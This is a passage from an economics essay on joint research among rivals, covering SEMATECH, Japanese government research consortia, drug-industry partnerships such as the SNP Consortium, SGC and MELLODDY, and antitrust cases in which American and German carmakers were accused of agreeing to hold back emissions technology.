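American chip makers won back much of their world market share after SEMATECH began, and some people in the industry gave it part of the credit. Irwin and Klenow list other causes: a sharp fall in the dollar, a trade agreement with Japan that reduced foreign competition, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors. Their method removes any effect that was the same for every American firm in a given year, but these changes may have affected firms differently. A weaker dollar matters more to heavy exporters, and a trade agreement on chips may do little for a firm that makes solar cells.

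Their own results on profits suggest that something like this happened. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points more than non-members', measured as a share of sales. If the sharing hypothesis explained the whole increase, it would have equalled the saving on research, about 1.4 per cent of sales. Dropping Intel from the sample did not change the findings, so its success with microprocessors was not the only reason for them. The productivity results were too imprecise to show whether SEMATECH had any effect.

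### Paying for a laboratory that nobody owns

SEMATECH's later members mostly gained by sharing the cost of improving their suppliers. Other consortia in the industry had that aim from the start. In 1997 Intel and several other chip makers formed EUV LLC, a company that paid US national laboratories to develop extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing finer circuits with light of very short wavelength. The chip makers did not intend to make the lithography machines themselves. A Dutch supplier, ASML, eventually sold the machines to the industry, including companies that had not paid for the early research.

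This looks more like commitment than anything SEMATECH did. Chip makers did not use the machines in mass production until around 2019, and a company that waited could expect to buy one anyway. A member might still prefer to pay because the machine would arrive sooner, or because it feared that without its money the project would fail.

Imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, has used a shared laboratory since 1984. Chip makers and their suppliers pay to join research programmes and send engineers to work alongside imec's own staff. Because imec doesn't sell chips, members can discuss problems with it without informing a competitor, though they still decide what to tell it. Imec also employs its own researchers, so the work depends less on which engineers members are willing to lend.

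Shared laboratories of this kind are expensive, and many rely on public money that governments can withdraw. The US Congress funded a National Semiconductor Technology Center in 2022, but in August 2025 the Commerce Department took back the funding from Natcast, the non-profit that was to run it.

### Japan's chip project and the consortia that followed

Americans modelled SEMATECH partly on Japan's VLSI project, named after the "very large scale integrated" circuits it was meant to produce. The project is usually dated 1976 to 1980. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, dates it from 1975 to 1985 and gives a budget of 130 billion yen (about $591 million), of which the government paid 22 per cent. The longer period may include related programmes.

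Japanese companies led the world in chips after the project, and it became the standard example of successful joint research. As evidence, their success has the same weakness as the American recovery after SEMATECH, because it is a single case and nobody knows how well the companies would have done without the project. However, Japan later organised enough consortia for economists to compare them.

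Branstetter and Sakakibara's first study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), found that firms that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Supplementary tables to the 1998 version compare each firm with itself over time. In that comparison, one more consortium is associated with about 2.3 per cent more US patents for the same research spending, though the estimate is only just statistically significant.

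The evidence for an effect on spending is less convincing. When different firms are compared, each extra consortium is associated with 1.4 per cent more research spending. When the same firm is compared across years, the increase is less than 0.1 per cent and could easily be zero. Firms that spent heavily on research joined more consortia, but there is little sign that joining made them spend more. A real effect would have been hard to detect, because the number of consortia a firm belonged to changed very little from year to year.

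An average near zero could also result from opposite effects in different consortia. Sakakibara studied 267 Japanese firms over thirteen years and found that they raised their research spending when they joined consortia whose members had different technical skills. They were more likely to cut it when the members had similar skills. The explanation is that a firm has more to learn from partners who know different things, and must do its own research to understand them. Japanese companies customarily set up in-house groups to absorb a consortium's results. Similar firms have less to learn from one another and more duplicate research to cut. If so, the fall in spending at SEMATECH is to be expected, since its members were all chip makers.

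### When consortia produced more patents

In a second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) tried to measure what research produced rather than what firms spent on it. They collected data on Japanese government-sponsored consortia that began between 1980 and 1992, about 145 of which had enough information to use. Officials at the Japanese patent office identified the patent classes that best matched each consortium's goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared the counts with those of other research-intensive firms.

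Members and non-members both patented more in the target fields once a consortium had begun, perhaps because the government chose fields that were already growing or because knowledge leaked to non-members. Members patented more than non-members, but the simplest comparison exaggerates the difference. It puts members more than 60 per cent ahead in the year a consortium started, too early for much joint research to have produced anything. In a stricter comparison that allows for permanent differences between firms and between projects, the advantage shrinks to about 5 per cent.

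Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura found a larger gain in their study of robot technology. Japanese firms became 13 per cent more productive in their robotics research after taking part in government consortia, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019).

The timing of the patents suggests that members held back some of their results. Their lead in patenting over other firms shrank between about the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were finishing, and then grew again. Until 1990, many patents from the joint research had to go to the consortium, not the firm that made the discovery. A firm with a promising idea therefore had a reason to wait until the project was over and patent it alone. Firms may instead have needed a few years to develop what they had learned. But companies told the researchers in interviews that they often ran their own parallel programme when joint research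 looked commercially promising. At least some of the duplication that consortia were supposed to remove therefore continued.

Branstetter and Sakakibara also examined which consortia did best. They measured how similar members' technologies were by comparing members' patents, and how directly members competed by counting how often they met in 591 product markets. In one of their main comparisons, a one-standard-deviation increase in technological similarity was associated with about 14 per cent more patents, and the same increase in direct competition with about 8 per cent fewer.

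Similarity in technology and overlap in customers are easy to confuse because rivals often use similar technology, but they affect a consortium's results in opposite ways. Members with similar technologies can use one another's findings, while members with the same customers have a reason not to share them. On this evidence, the best partners are firms with similar technologies and different customers.

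The finding on technology is more reliable than the finding on competition. The technology finding held in every version of the analysis, including one that compared members of the same consortium. In that version, the competition finding could have been due to chance. In a smaller set of consortia, competitors instead appeared to do slightly better, though that too could have been chance. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that they may have measured competition less accurately than technology. The competition finding is consistent with the theory that rivals make poor research partners, but it is weak evidence for it.

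For a smaller group of consortia, managers answered a survey about the kind of research involved. Consortia that scored one standard deviation higher on basic research had roughly a third more patents. A plausible reason is that rivals have less to fear from sharing results that are far from becoming a product. How centrally a consortium was run made no clear difference.

However, the scale combined how basic the research was with how ambitious the project was and how developed the industry was. Firms may patent more in a young field because there is more left to discover, with or without a consortium. The survey also did not allow the strictest kind of comparison, because all members of a consortium received the same score. The data therefore support basic research as a good subject for rivals to share, but part of the advantage may come from the fields they chose.

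Consortia with larger budgets produced few additional patents once the analysis controlled for their members and what they worked on. Branstetter and Sakakibara take this to mean that a consortium's design matters more than its budget. They also suggest that measurement error may have hidden a real effect. They did not know how much each firm received or when it spent the money, so they had to divide every budget equally between members and years.

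## Drug discovery and the limits of the precompetitive

Japanese consortia did best when they worked on basic research. Drug companies have pooled basic research too, but on the whole they decide what to share by whether any of them expects to sell it, not by how basic it is. That expectation changes with patent law, the cost of the work and the odds that it will fail. In the 1990s some companies paid heavily for private access to fragments of genes that nobody yet knew how to use, while others paid to give the same kind of fragments away. More recently, ten companies trained a computer model together on measurements from their own drug projects.

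### Who could own a piece of a gene

In 1991 Craig Venter, a biologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), devised a way of identifying genes by short stretches of their sequence, or tags. He could produce almost a hundred tags a day. NIH applied for patents on the tags and on the genes they came from, although it did not know what most of the genes did. Sturdy (2025), in *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*, traces the rush to patent genes that followed. By early 1994 two new companies, Human Genome Sciences and Incyte, claimed to have filed patent applications on almost 50,000 sequences between them.

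A drug company that wanted to study one of those genes might now have to buy a licence before finding out whether the gene mattered. In 1993 SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' collection of gene sequences. A year later Merck instead put an initial $10 million into university laboratories that would identify sequences of the same kind and publish them, which would stop anyone else from patenting them. Alan Williamson, the Merck executive behind the project, argued that research tools were "generally 'pre-competitive' for the pharmaceutical companies."

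Gene sequences were precompetitive for Merck because it sold drugs, but they were Incyte's product because it sold access to them. Whether research is precompetitive therefore depends on what a company sells as well as on the research.

What counts as precompetitive also depends on the patent office. In 1995 the US office stopped requiring that an invention have a "substantial" use, which implied that usefulness in research was enough, and in 1998 it granted Incyte a patent on gene fragments. Scientists objected, and so did Williamson. The office restored the requirement in 2001, and an appeal court backed it in 2005 by refusing Monsanto a patent on fragments of maize genes. After that, an applicant had to know what a gene did. In 1998 a company that didn't patent gene fragments risked having to pay someone else for them later, even though they were no more useful then than in 2001.

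Sturdy concludes that the large drug companies published genetic data to protect their position against biotechnology firms, not out of public spirit. Some of the companies that later paid for public data had first tried to buy or build private collections, which fits this conclusion.

### A map free to everyone

The next dispute was over SNPs, the places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. Researchers hoped a map of SNPs would help them find the genes involved in disease. In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in a French firm, Genset, to build private SNP databases and patent the most promising entries. Bristol-Myers Squibb was reportedly preparing a similar venture with two partners. Less than two years later, Bristol-Myers Squibb was one of ten drug companies that founded the SNP Consortium to put a map in the public domain.

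According to The SNP Consortium's *Program Summary* (1999), each company promised $3 million over two years, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, added $14 million. Members could not withdraw unless the project underperformed. They committed money in advance instead of supplying effort, which dealt with the temptation to cut one's own research while sharing the results. The consortium had no laboratory and hired three sequencing centres to find SNPs and another at Stanford to help locate them on the genome. It set quarterly targets and could move work away from a centre that missed them.

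The consortium might have helped outsiders to patent SNPs if it had released each one as soon as a centre found it. It therefore held SNPs back until it knew their positions, and meanwhile filed patent applications to establish when it had found them. Once a SNP was ready for release, the consortium converted the application into a registration, which put the discovery on record but gave up the right to a patent. Members received the data at the same time as everyone else.

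The consortium planned to find 300,000 SNPs. *Openness as infrastructure* reports that the consortium had released 1.4 million by the end of 2001 and 1.8 million in all, for a little over $50 million. That is about $28 each, compared with the $147 implied by the original budget. Joint funding does not explain all of the improvement, because the consortium relied on the publicly funded Human Genome Project to locate most of its SNPs.

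The companies' willingness to pay is harder to explain than the result. According to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1999), the consortium told US authorities when it registered as a joint venture that its members would share financial risk and avoid duplicating work. These are good reasons for ten companies to fund one map together, but not for giving it to companies that hadn't contributed. Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* describes the choice as spending a few million dollars together or tens of millions alone, but a company could also have paid nothing and used the map anyway. Merck was not among the ten founders, even though Williamson had led the 1997 discussion at which a government advisory council proposed a public collection of SNPs.

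The threat of private ownership explains why the companies paid for the project. If the project had collapsed, each company might have owed licence fees to Genset or a similar firm for years, and $3 million was a small price for reducing that risk. The consortium's planning papers show that it considered waiting for academic scientists to do the work, or licensing the results from specialised firms, but judged the quality and timing of the existing projects inadequate.

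Genetic data stayed private where one company's business depended on them. Myriad Genetics had a US monopoly on commercial testing for mutations in two breast cancer genes. It stopped sharing most of its data on them in 2004, according to *Sorry you asked?*, an account of the legal battles over gene patents.

### Protein structures without patents

Knowing a protein's shape helps researchers design a drug that acts on it, but most proteins never lead to a drug. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), a non-profit partnership founded in 2004, works out protein shapes and publishes them. It later also began making chemical probes, which are small molecules that act on a particular protein so that researchers can learn what the protein does. Companies, governments and foundations pay for the work. The SGC reports having roughly 250 scientists in six main laboratories in Canada, the United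 States and Europe (SGC 2024).

SGC takes out no patents and must make all data, reagents and tools public without restriction, including those it develops with companies. By 2013 it had produced 1,195 protein structures, 98 antibodies, and 17 chemical probes and compound tools, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*.

Members of SGC can influence what it studies, but they cannot keep the results to themselves. A company that asks for the structure of an obscure protein also reveals what it is working on. *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, a study of SGC, found that the consortium acted as an intermediary. Companies could disclose their research problems to it with little risk that rivals would benefit, while academic scientists had enough freedom to find the work worth doing. SGC could therefore publish a result without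 revealing which company had wanted it.

Companies that had not paid for the research were sometimes the first to take its results further. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, which argues for SGC's model, counts ten clinical trials that had followed from open research by early 2015. GSK ran one, and small biotechnology firms or start-ups ran the other nine. SGC's members had thus helped outsiders to enter, but they could also learn from nine trials they had not paid for. The count does not show how many of those trials would have taken place anyway.

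The main outside assessment, RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium*, does not settle this either. SGC commissioned the evaluation, which reports that the consortium is a viable model, and that funders regard its results as reliable and see its work as a way to "de-risk" new science. Jones, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2014) summarise the evaluation in *The Structural Genomics Consortium*. The evaluation considered SGC alongside other partnerships, but its evidence came largely from people involved with the consortium, many of whom had already chosen to fund it. A stronger test would compare later drug projects on proteins SGC studied with projects on similar proteins it did not study.

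### When governments pay half

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) began in 2007 as a partnership between the European Commission and the drug industry's European federation. Companies propose a project, academic groups apply to join it, and the Commission and the industry contribute equally. *Models and methods*, a review of six IMI projects, puts the partnership's total budget at €5.2 billion. The companies contribute mostly in kind, through staff time, laboratory work, data and compounds, while the public money goes to universities, small firms and other partners.

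Contributions in kind are hard to value, as were the researchers whom members lent to MCC. IMI participants own what they produce and give one another access to it for research, a more cautious rule than those of the SNP Consortium and SGC. A company can therefore join without placing everything in the public domain. The Innovative Health Initiative replaced IMI in 2021, with a planned budget of about €2.4 billion, and brought in medical device makers.

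IMI had more than forty projects by 2013, according to *The Innovative Medicines Initiative* by Vaudano, an IMI staff member. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (2025) reports that a later project, eTRANSAFE, persuaded companies to share information from over 10,000 drug-safety studies. Companies compete to find drugs that work, but they all want to recognise poisonous molecules early, and a toxicity result is less likely than a promising new drug to reveal a company's plans.

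IMI also extended precompetitive collaboration into clinical trials. *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines* describes its antibiotic programme, which could cost up to €500 million and was to support everything from laboratory work on bacterial walls to the final trials before approval. Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so even a successful one may sell poorly. Companies therefore risked little by working with rivals on drugs that offered too little profit to develop alone.

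Vaudano presents IMI's achievements as evidence that the model is efficient. The achievements show that rivals could complete joint projects, but not what the same companies and universities would have done without IMI. Because companies choose the topics, some of the public money may have paid for work they would have done anyway. The same question arose at SEMATECH.

### Training one model on ten companies' data

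MELLODDY, an IMI project that ran from 2019 to 2022, let ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, learn from one another's compounds without seeing them. It cost about €18 million, of which €8 million was public money. Each company had years of measurements showing which molecules affected which proteins. A computer model trained on such measurements can predict how a new molecule will behave, and its predictions are usually better when the data cover a wider range of molecules. But the structures of its molecules are among a drug company's most valuable secrets.

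The companies used federated learning, in which participants keep their data in place and share only changes to the model. The model was a neural network with two parts. The first part, shared by all ten companies, turned a molecule's structure into a set of numbers describing its important features. Each company had its own private version of the second part, which used those numbers to predict the results of that company's laboratory tests.

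Each company put its molecules into a standard format and trained the network on its own data for a while. It then sent the changes to the shared part in a protected form that the other companies could not read. The system combined the changes from all ten companies and sent back an improved shared part for the next round. Because the second part stayed private, companies did not have to tell one another what their tests measured. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes the exchange as limited to secure updates of the model's parameters.

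The secrecy made it difficult to test the model fairly. Researchers normally hold back some molecules during training and then check how well the model predicts their behaviour. If AstraZeneca held back a molecule while Bayer trained on a near-copy, the score would overstate how well the model predicts unfamiliar molecules. The usual solution is to group similar molecules before dividing the data, but comparing molecules across companies would have revealed which structures they had in common. MELLODDY therefore needed a rule that each company could apply to its own molecules without seeing anyone else's.

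*Don't Overweight Weights*, a study from the project, gives its scale in the first year as more than 60 million data points. The final model used over 2.6 billion measurements on more than 21 million compounds, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026). All ten companies' models improved, but only modestly. The review reports the gains as a share of the distance between the old score and a perfect score of 1:

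gain = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The gain was 4 per cent on the main measure of how well the model picked out active molecules, where companies' own models had already scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A model that scored 0.70 would rise to about 0.71. For predictions of how strong an effect would be, the gain was 2 per cent, which would raise a typical score of 0.35 to about 0.36. The range of molecules for which the model could make a confident prediction grew more, by a median of 12 per cent. That may be the more useful result, since chemists most need help with molecules unlike those they have already tested.

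Of these four bodies, MELLODDY had the best comparison group, because each company could compare the joint model with one trained only on its own data. The comparison covers only predictions, not new drugs or money saved. The small gains suggest that a large company's own records already contain much of what a model can learn from this kind of data. Differences between the companies' tests, which federated learning does not remove, may also have limited the benefit.

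Newer projects apply federated learning to other kinds of data. Lilly lets smaller companies use its prediction models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. TuneLab resembles a barter more than a consortium, because Lilly owns the platform and sets the terms. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) also describes FAITE, a pilot in which five companies are testing federated learning on antibodies and other biologic drugs. Another group, which includes AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, has used the method to train OpenFold3, a model that predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together.

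SGC is instead producing new data that anyone can use. Its June 2026 backgrounder describes a shared data platform called AIRCHECK and open contests for testing machine-learning models. Producing new data avoids the need to persuade companies to open their archives. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* (2026) reports that companies are often unwilling to share their compound libraries, even when the compounds have failed.

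### What news of a failure is worth

Companies do not usually hide that they have abandoned a drug, even if they keep the data to themselves. In 2018 Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's result, and Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped three trials of a similar drug that it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

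Krieger measured how common such reactions were, using 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Each project is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against two diseases counts twice. Krieger compared projects whose companies had just learned of a rival's failure with projects of the same age and in the same disease area whose companies had not. The table shows how much more often companies ended their own projects within two quarters of the news.

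| Rival's failed project | Change in rate of ending own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | no clear change |

The first of these reactions was concentrated in the six months after the news. The results were similar when Krieger looked only at younger projects, most of which would not yet have finished their own trials. This suggests that firms were learning from the news, and that the pattern was not just drugs with the same mechanism failing independently at about the same time.

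Companies ended an average of only 1.2 per cent of projects in any quarter, so a doubling means that the most relevant kind of bad news raises the chance of stopping a project within six months from about one in forty to one in twenty. Most companies carry on, perhaps because they believe their compound is better than the one that failed.

Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have spent 3.7 per cent more time on phase II projects, and that the news redirected more than $2 billion of research money. The calculation is rough. It leaves out how companies would choose projects if they could not see one another's failures, and it cannot show whether they were right to stop.

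The study also suggests that drug companies have less reason to wait for one another than oil companies do. A drug's patent continues to run during its trials, so delay uses up the years in which the company can sell the drug without competition. Projects with many rivals using the same mechanism were about 24 per cent more likely to end at any given point. Krieger explains this by arguing that companies start riskier projects when they expect to learn from their rivals. Alternatively, popular mechanisms may attract weaker projects. If Krieger is right, pooling drug trials would mainly prevent duplication, because companies are not delaying projects to wait for one another.

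Drug companies may run too few trials of novel drugs. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) found that novel drug candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs. But incremental candidates are easier to evaluate because they rest on better-established science. The trials that would teach rivals the most can therefore be unattractive to the company paying for them.

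### Arch2POCM and the trials nobody pooled

Arch2POCM was an attempt to pay for those trials. People from SGC and Sage Bionetworks, another non-profit, developed the plan, and its supporters met in April 2011 to discuss it. Companies and public funders would jointly choose proteins that no successful drug had yet acted on, make compounds against them, and test the compounds in patients far enough to learn whether targeting each protein worked. Nobody would patent the compounds, and the partnership would publish every result, including the failures. All the companies could then abandon the targets that failed, and each could design its own drugs for those that worked.

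The partnership did not start as planned. The immediate obstacle seems to have been money. The organisers do not appear to have published a full account, so the deeper reasons have to be inferred from what companies stood to gain and lose.

Drug development certainly failed often enough to make the idea attractive. According to the National Academies' *Workshop Summary*, only about 11 per cent of the compounds that ten large companies first tested in people between 1991 and 2000 reached registration. But a high failure rate does not appeal equally to every company. Suppose five companies each plan to spend 40 on testing the same idea, which has a one in ten chance of working. If they pool a single trial, each pays 8 and saves 32. One of them, however, is two years ahead, and if the idea works, that lead is worth 400. A published success would tell the other four to hurry, so if pooling costs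 the leader its whole advantage, it gives up an expected 40 to save 32. It joins only if

its saving on the trial > chance of success × value of its lead

This condition helps explain why the precompetitive line moves. Costlier trials and lower odds of success both make sharing more attractive. If the chance of success were one in twenty, the leader would expect to lose only 20 and would join. It would also join if its lead were worth 100, as it might be for an antibiotic. Patent law affects the value of the lead, because a company with a strong patent has less to fear from rivals learning that its idea works.

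The four followers would welcome the pool, but each would be better off if the others paid. The SNP Consortium's members were also tempted to let others pay, but they had more reason to join. Their $3 million was cheap compared with a share in a programme of clinical trials, and if they stayed out, they risked leaving the map to somebody who would charge for it. A company that declined to join Arch2POCM, by contrast, could expect to read the results for free, and Krieger's evidence shows that companies already act on such news.

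The partnership might also have saved companies less than it promised, because those with different compounds could have carried on after a failure, as Pfizer's rivals did with their CETP drugs.

Companies in IMI's antibiotic programme agreed to share even late trials when governments paid much of the cost and the market was poor, which suggests that the clinical stage alone did not prevent sharing. The most likely explanation for Arch2POCM's difficulties is therefore the value of a lead, together with the lack of a comparable subsidy. This is still an inference from one failed plan, and a new organisation asking for large sums may fail for more ordinary reasons.

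M4K Pharma, a Canadian company that grew out of SGC's work, made a later attempt in a smaller market. It set out to develop a patent-free drug for a rare childhood brain cancer. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* (2018) describes the company's plan to extend open research through clinical trials and into treatment. One benefit it lists, which companies usually leave out of their own calculations, is that if they published their failures, fewer patients would have to take part in trials that repeat them.

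## When joint research restrains competition

Drug companies have mostly pooled research in areas where they did not expect to compete. When the members of a joint venture do compete in the area they are researching, they can harm their customers by using the venture to help fix prices or by agreeing to hold back improvements that each would otherwise have made.

### Fixing prices and holding back improvements

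A research venture gives rivals a reason to meet regularly and can show them one another's costs. It can also hold a price cartel together, because a member that cheats on prices may lose the research too. Suppose a firm earns an extra 10 a year from fixed prices but could gain 60 at once by undercutting the others, who would then end the arrangement. At an interest rate of 20 per cent, 10 a year is worth 50 today, so the firm cheats. If it would also lose joint research worth 5 a year, its total loss would be 75, so it keeps its prices high.

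Rival firms can restrain competition without discussing prices, by agreeing to hold back improvements. In a hypothetical example, three carmakers can each fit a better exhaust cleaner at a cost of 50. A company that fits it alone wins sales worth 80, and one left behind loses the same amount. Each will therefore fit the cleaner whatever the others do. Once all three have it, none has gained any sales and each is 50 worse off. If they agree not to fit it, each saves 50, but their customers never get the cleaner.

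An agreement not to innovate is harder to detect than price-fixing, which leaves high prices for an investigator to examine. The only trace is a missing product, and companies have many innocent reasons for not making one. They may have tried and failed, or decided that buyers would not pay for it. Delays and cuts in research spending also prove little. Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico put off drilling without any agreement to do so, and companies that share results may spend less because they are cancelling duplicate work. An investigator usually needs documents or an informer to distinguish an agreement from these innocent explanations.

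### Smog controls and the American carmakers

In the early 1950s a chemist in California, Arie Haagen-Smit, showed that petrol vapour and other gases from car exhausts turn into smog in sunlight. The carmakers gave the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members made 99 per cent of the cars, trucks and buses produced in the United States. In July 1955 the carmakers signed an agreement to share patents and technical data on pollution controls.

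According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), no company in the agreement could release information about a control device, or announce that it would use one, unless the others agreed. The agreement otherwise looked like an ordinary research joint venture.

The Justice Department sued the association and the four largest carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, in January 1969. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying other companies' patents on them. TIME's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes the main examples. One was a simple connection that fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. Carmakers fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models, but the government claimed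 they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also claimed executives had falsely called it technologically impossible to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and changed their minds only after outside companies had developed similar devices.

The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government wanted, and the government had indeed encouraged the companies to cooperate.

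The fullest account of the evidence is a Justice Department memorandum that recommended criminal charges. Congressman Phillip Burton obtained it and had it printed in the Congressional Record (1971). It quotes an association document saying that the industry's board had decided to handle all work on the problem "on a non-competitive basis." In a paper drafted in January 1965, the association said that the industry was not prepared to start any voluntary programme to fit exhaust controls nationwide. However, the memorandum was the prosecutors' argument, and nobody tested it in court. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment.

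The memorandum also contains evidence for a more innocent explanation of the delay. The head of General Motors' fuels department wrote that exhaust controls could not be justified on a business basis, because they did not improve a car's performance or appearance and only legislation was likely to make them pay. If that was true of every company, each might have delayed without consulting the others.

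But in that case, it is hard to see why they needed a veto. Most plausibly, they were worried about regulators as well as customers. A company that fitted a working device would have shown California that the device was practical, and the state could then have required it on every car. One company's announcement could impose costs on all the others. This is an inference, but it fits what happened with the 1966 models, when outside inventors, who did not make cars, showed that such devices were practical.

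The two sides settled after eight months of negotiation, and on 29 October 1969 the court approved a consent decree in which the companies admitted nothing. States and cities objected because they wanted a trial or an admission of liability that would help them claim triple damages. The court recorded in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that the companies had made clear they would not settle on those terms.

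The decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information on emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981). The court later replaced it with the narrower *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which still forbade agreements to delay installing pollution controls but expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research. The new decree expired after five years.

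The states and cities continued their own lawsuits but won very little. After an appeal court rejected their claims for damages, they asked for an order requiring the carmakers to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. In 1973 the district court dismissed 34 suits, even assuming that the companies had agreed to delay. It held that the antitrust laws exist to protect competition and could not be used to clean the air. It also noted that the agreement to share patents was not illegal in itself.

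No court decided whether the carmakers had agreed to delay, or by how long. The states and cities had dropped any attempt to prove a specific delay. The case still illustrates how an agreement to share research can contain a term that suppresses it. If every member must consent before any of them may use a result, the least willing member can hold up all the others.

### Tank sizes and the German carmakers

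On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for restricting competition over diesel emissions. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* reports that this was the first time the Commission had treated an agreement to limit technical development as a cartel. The case was separate from Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. A selective catalytic reduction (SCR) system removes them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. The solution sits in a tank that someone has to refill, and the distance a car can go before that is

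refill range = tank size / AdBlue used per kilometre

A 16-litre AdBlue tank lasts 16,000 kilometres if the car uses a litre every thousand kilometres. If the company doubles the dose to clean the exhaust more thoroughly, the same tank lasts only 8,000. Companies that have agreed on tank size and range have therefore also largely agreed on how much AdBlue their cars will use.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met to discuss developing selective catalytic reduction (SCR) systems. According to a letter from the European Commission's competition department, *Case AT.40178* (2021), they acted wrongly between 25 June 2009 and 1 October 2014 by coordinating tank sizes and refill ranges and exchanging information about the average consumption they assumed. The department concluded that this could restrict competition to clean exhausts more thoroughly than the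 law required. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had the technology to do better than the legal limits but avoided competing on it.

Volkswagen's share of the fine was about €502 million and BMW's about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had told the Commission about the cartel. All three companies acknowledged their part and settled, which reduced the fines by a tenth, and Volkswagen got a further reduction for cooperating. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) adds that the Commission cut the fines by 20 per cent because the case was the first of its kind.

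The Commission did not have to show that the agreement made any car dirtier, because EU law treats some agreements as illegal regardless of their effects, and the Commission classed this as one of them. The decision therefore gives little indication of how much cleaner the cars would have been if the companies had competed. The Commission had also suspected the companies of holding back filters for petrol cars, but dropped that charge for lack of evidence. It proved only the part of the case for which it had an informer and the companies' own admissions, which suggests that such agreements are difficult to detect from outside.

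The competition department's letter is unusual because it also lists eight kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The letter gives the department's own view and is not a formal Commission decision.

| Cooperation between the carmakers | Why the department did not pursue it |
|---|---|
| Developing a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company set up the software separately for its own models |
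| Concentrating joint work on liquid SCR systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardising the filler neck | Drivers can use any bottle or pump |
| Writing shared specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each company could demand more |
| Discussing quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can sell one product for every car |
| Discussing warnings to refill the tank | Buyers are unlikely to choose a car by its warnings, and common ones help when they change cars |
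| Planning places to refill | Drivers need them, and companies shared data on demand only in anonymous totals |
| Preparing a joint position on future emissions laws | The companies were trying to influence legislation, which must not become a way to coordinate their conduct |

Most of these arrangements left each company free to do more than the others. Shared specifications for parts set a minimum, whereas the agreement on tanks worked as a maximum. The filler neck is an exception because a common size leaves no room to differ, but its size does not affect how well the system cleans the exhaust. The last item in the table also differs from the American decree of 1969, which stopped carmakers from presenting a united front to regulators.

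### What American law protects

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement without examining their effects. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output as agreements of this kind. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Which approach applies often decides the case, because a company that has fixed prices cannot defend itself by showing that it had a good purpose.

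The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and to consider its effects on competition in research as well as in products. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and to organisations that develop technical standards in 2004. The 2004 change protects these organisations but not the companies that take part in them.

A venture can also reduce the damages it would owe if it lost an antitrust suit. A plaintiff who wins a private case normally receives three times its losses. But if the venture's members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, the plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. A venture that caused $10 million of harm would then owe a little over $10 million instead of $30 million. The government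 publishes the members' names and a general description of their plans, which is how the SNP Consortium's stated reasons for working together became public.

Notification covers only the activities the members have described. It is not approval, and the government can still sue to stop a venture it considers harmful.

The act does not cover most marketing agreements or unnecessary exchanges of price, cost or sales data. It also does not cover agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the members need the restriction to protect confidential information or to prevent one member from misusing what another has contributed.

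The act's exclusion of limits on other research matters most when companies agree to hold back improvements. The data exchange in the carmakers' 1955 arrangement would probably have qualified for protection. The veto over announcing or using a device probably would not, because it restricted what each company could do with its own products. A court would then have had to decide, without guidance from the act, whether to apply the rule of reason or condemn the veto outright. The same gap now matters to AI developers that want to agree to slow their work.

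### The European exemption

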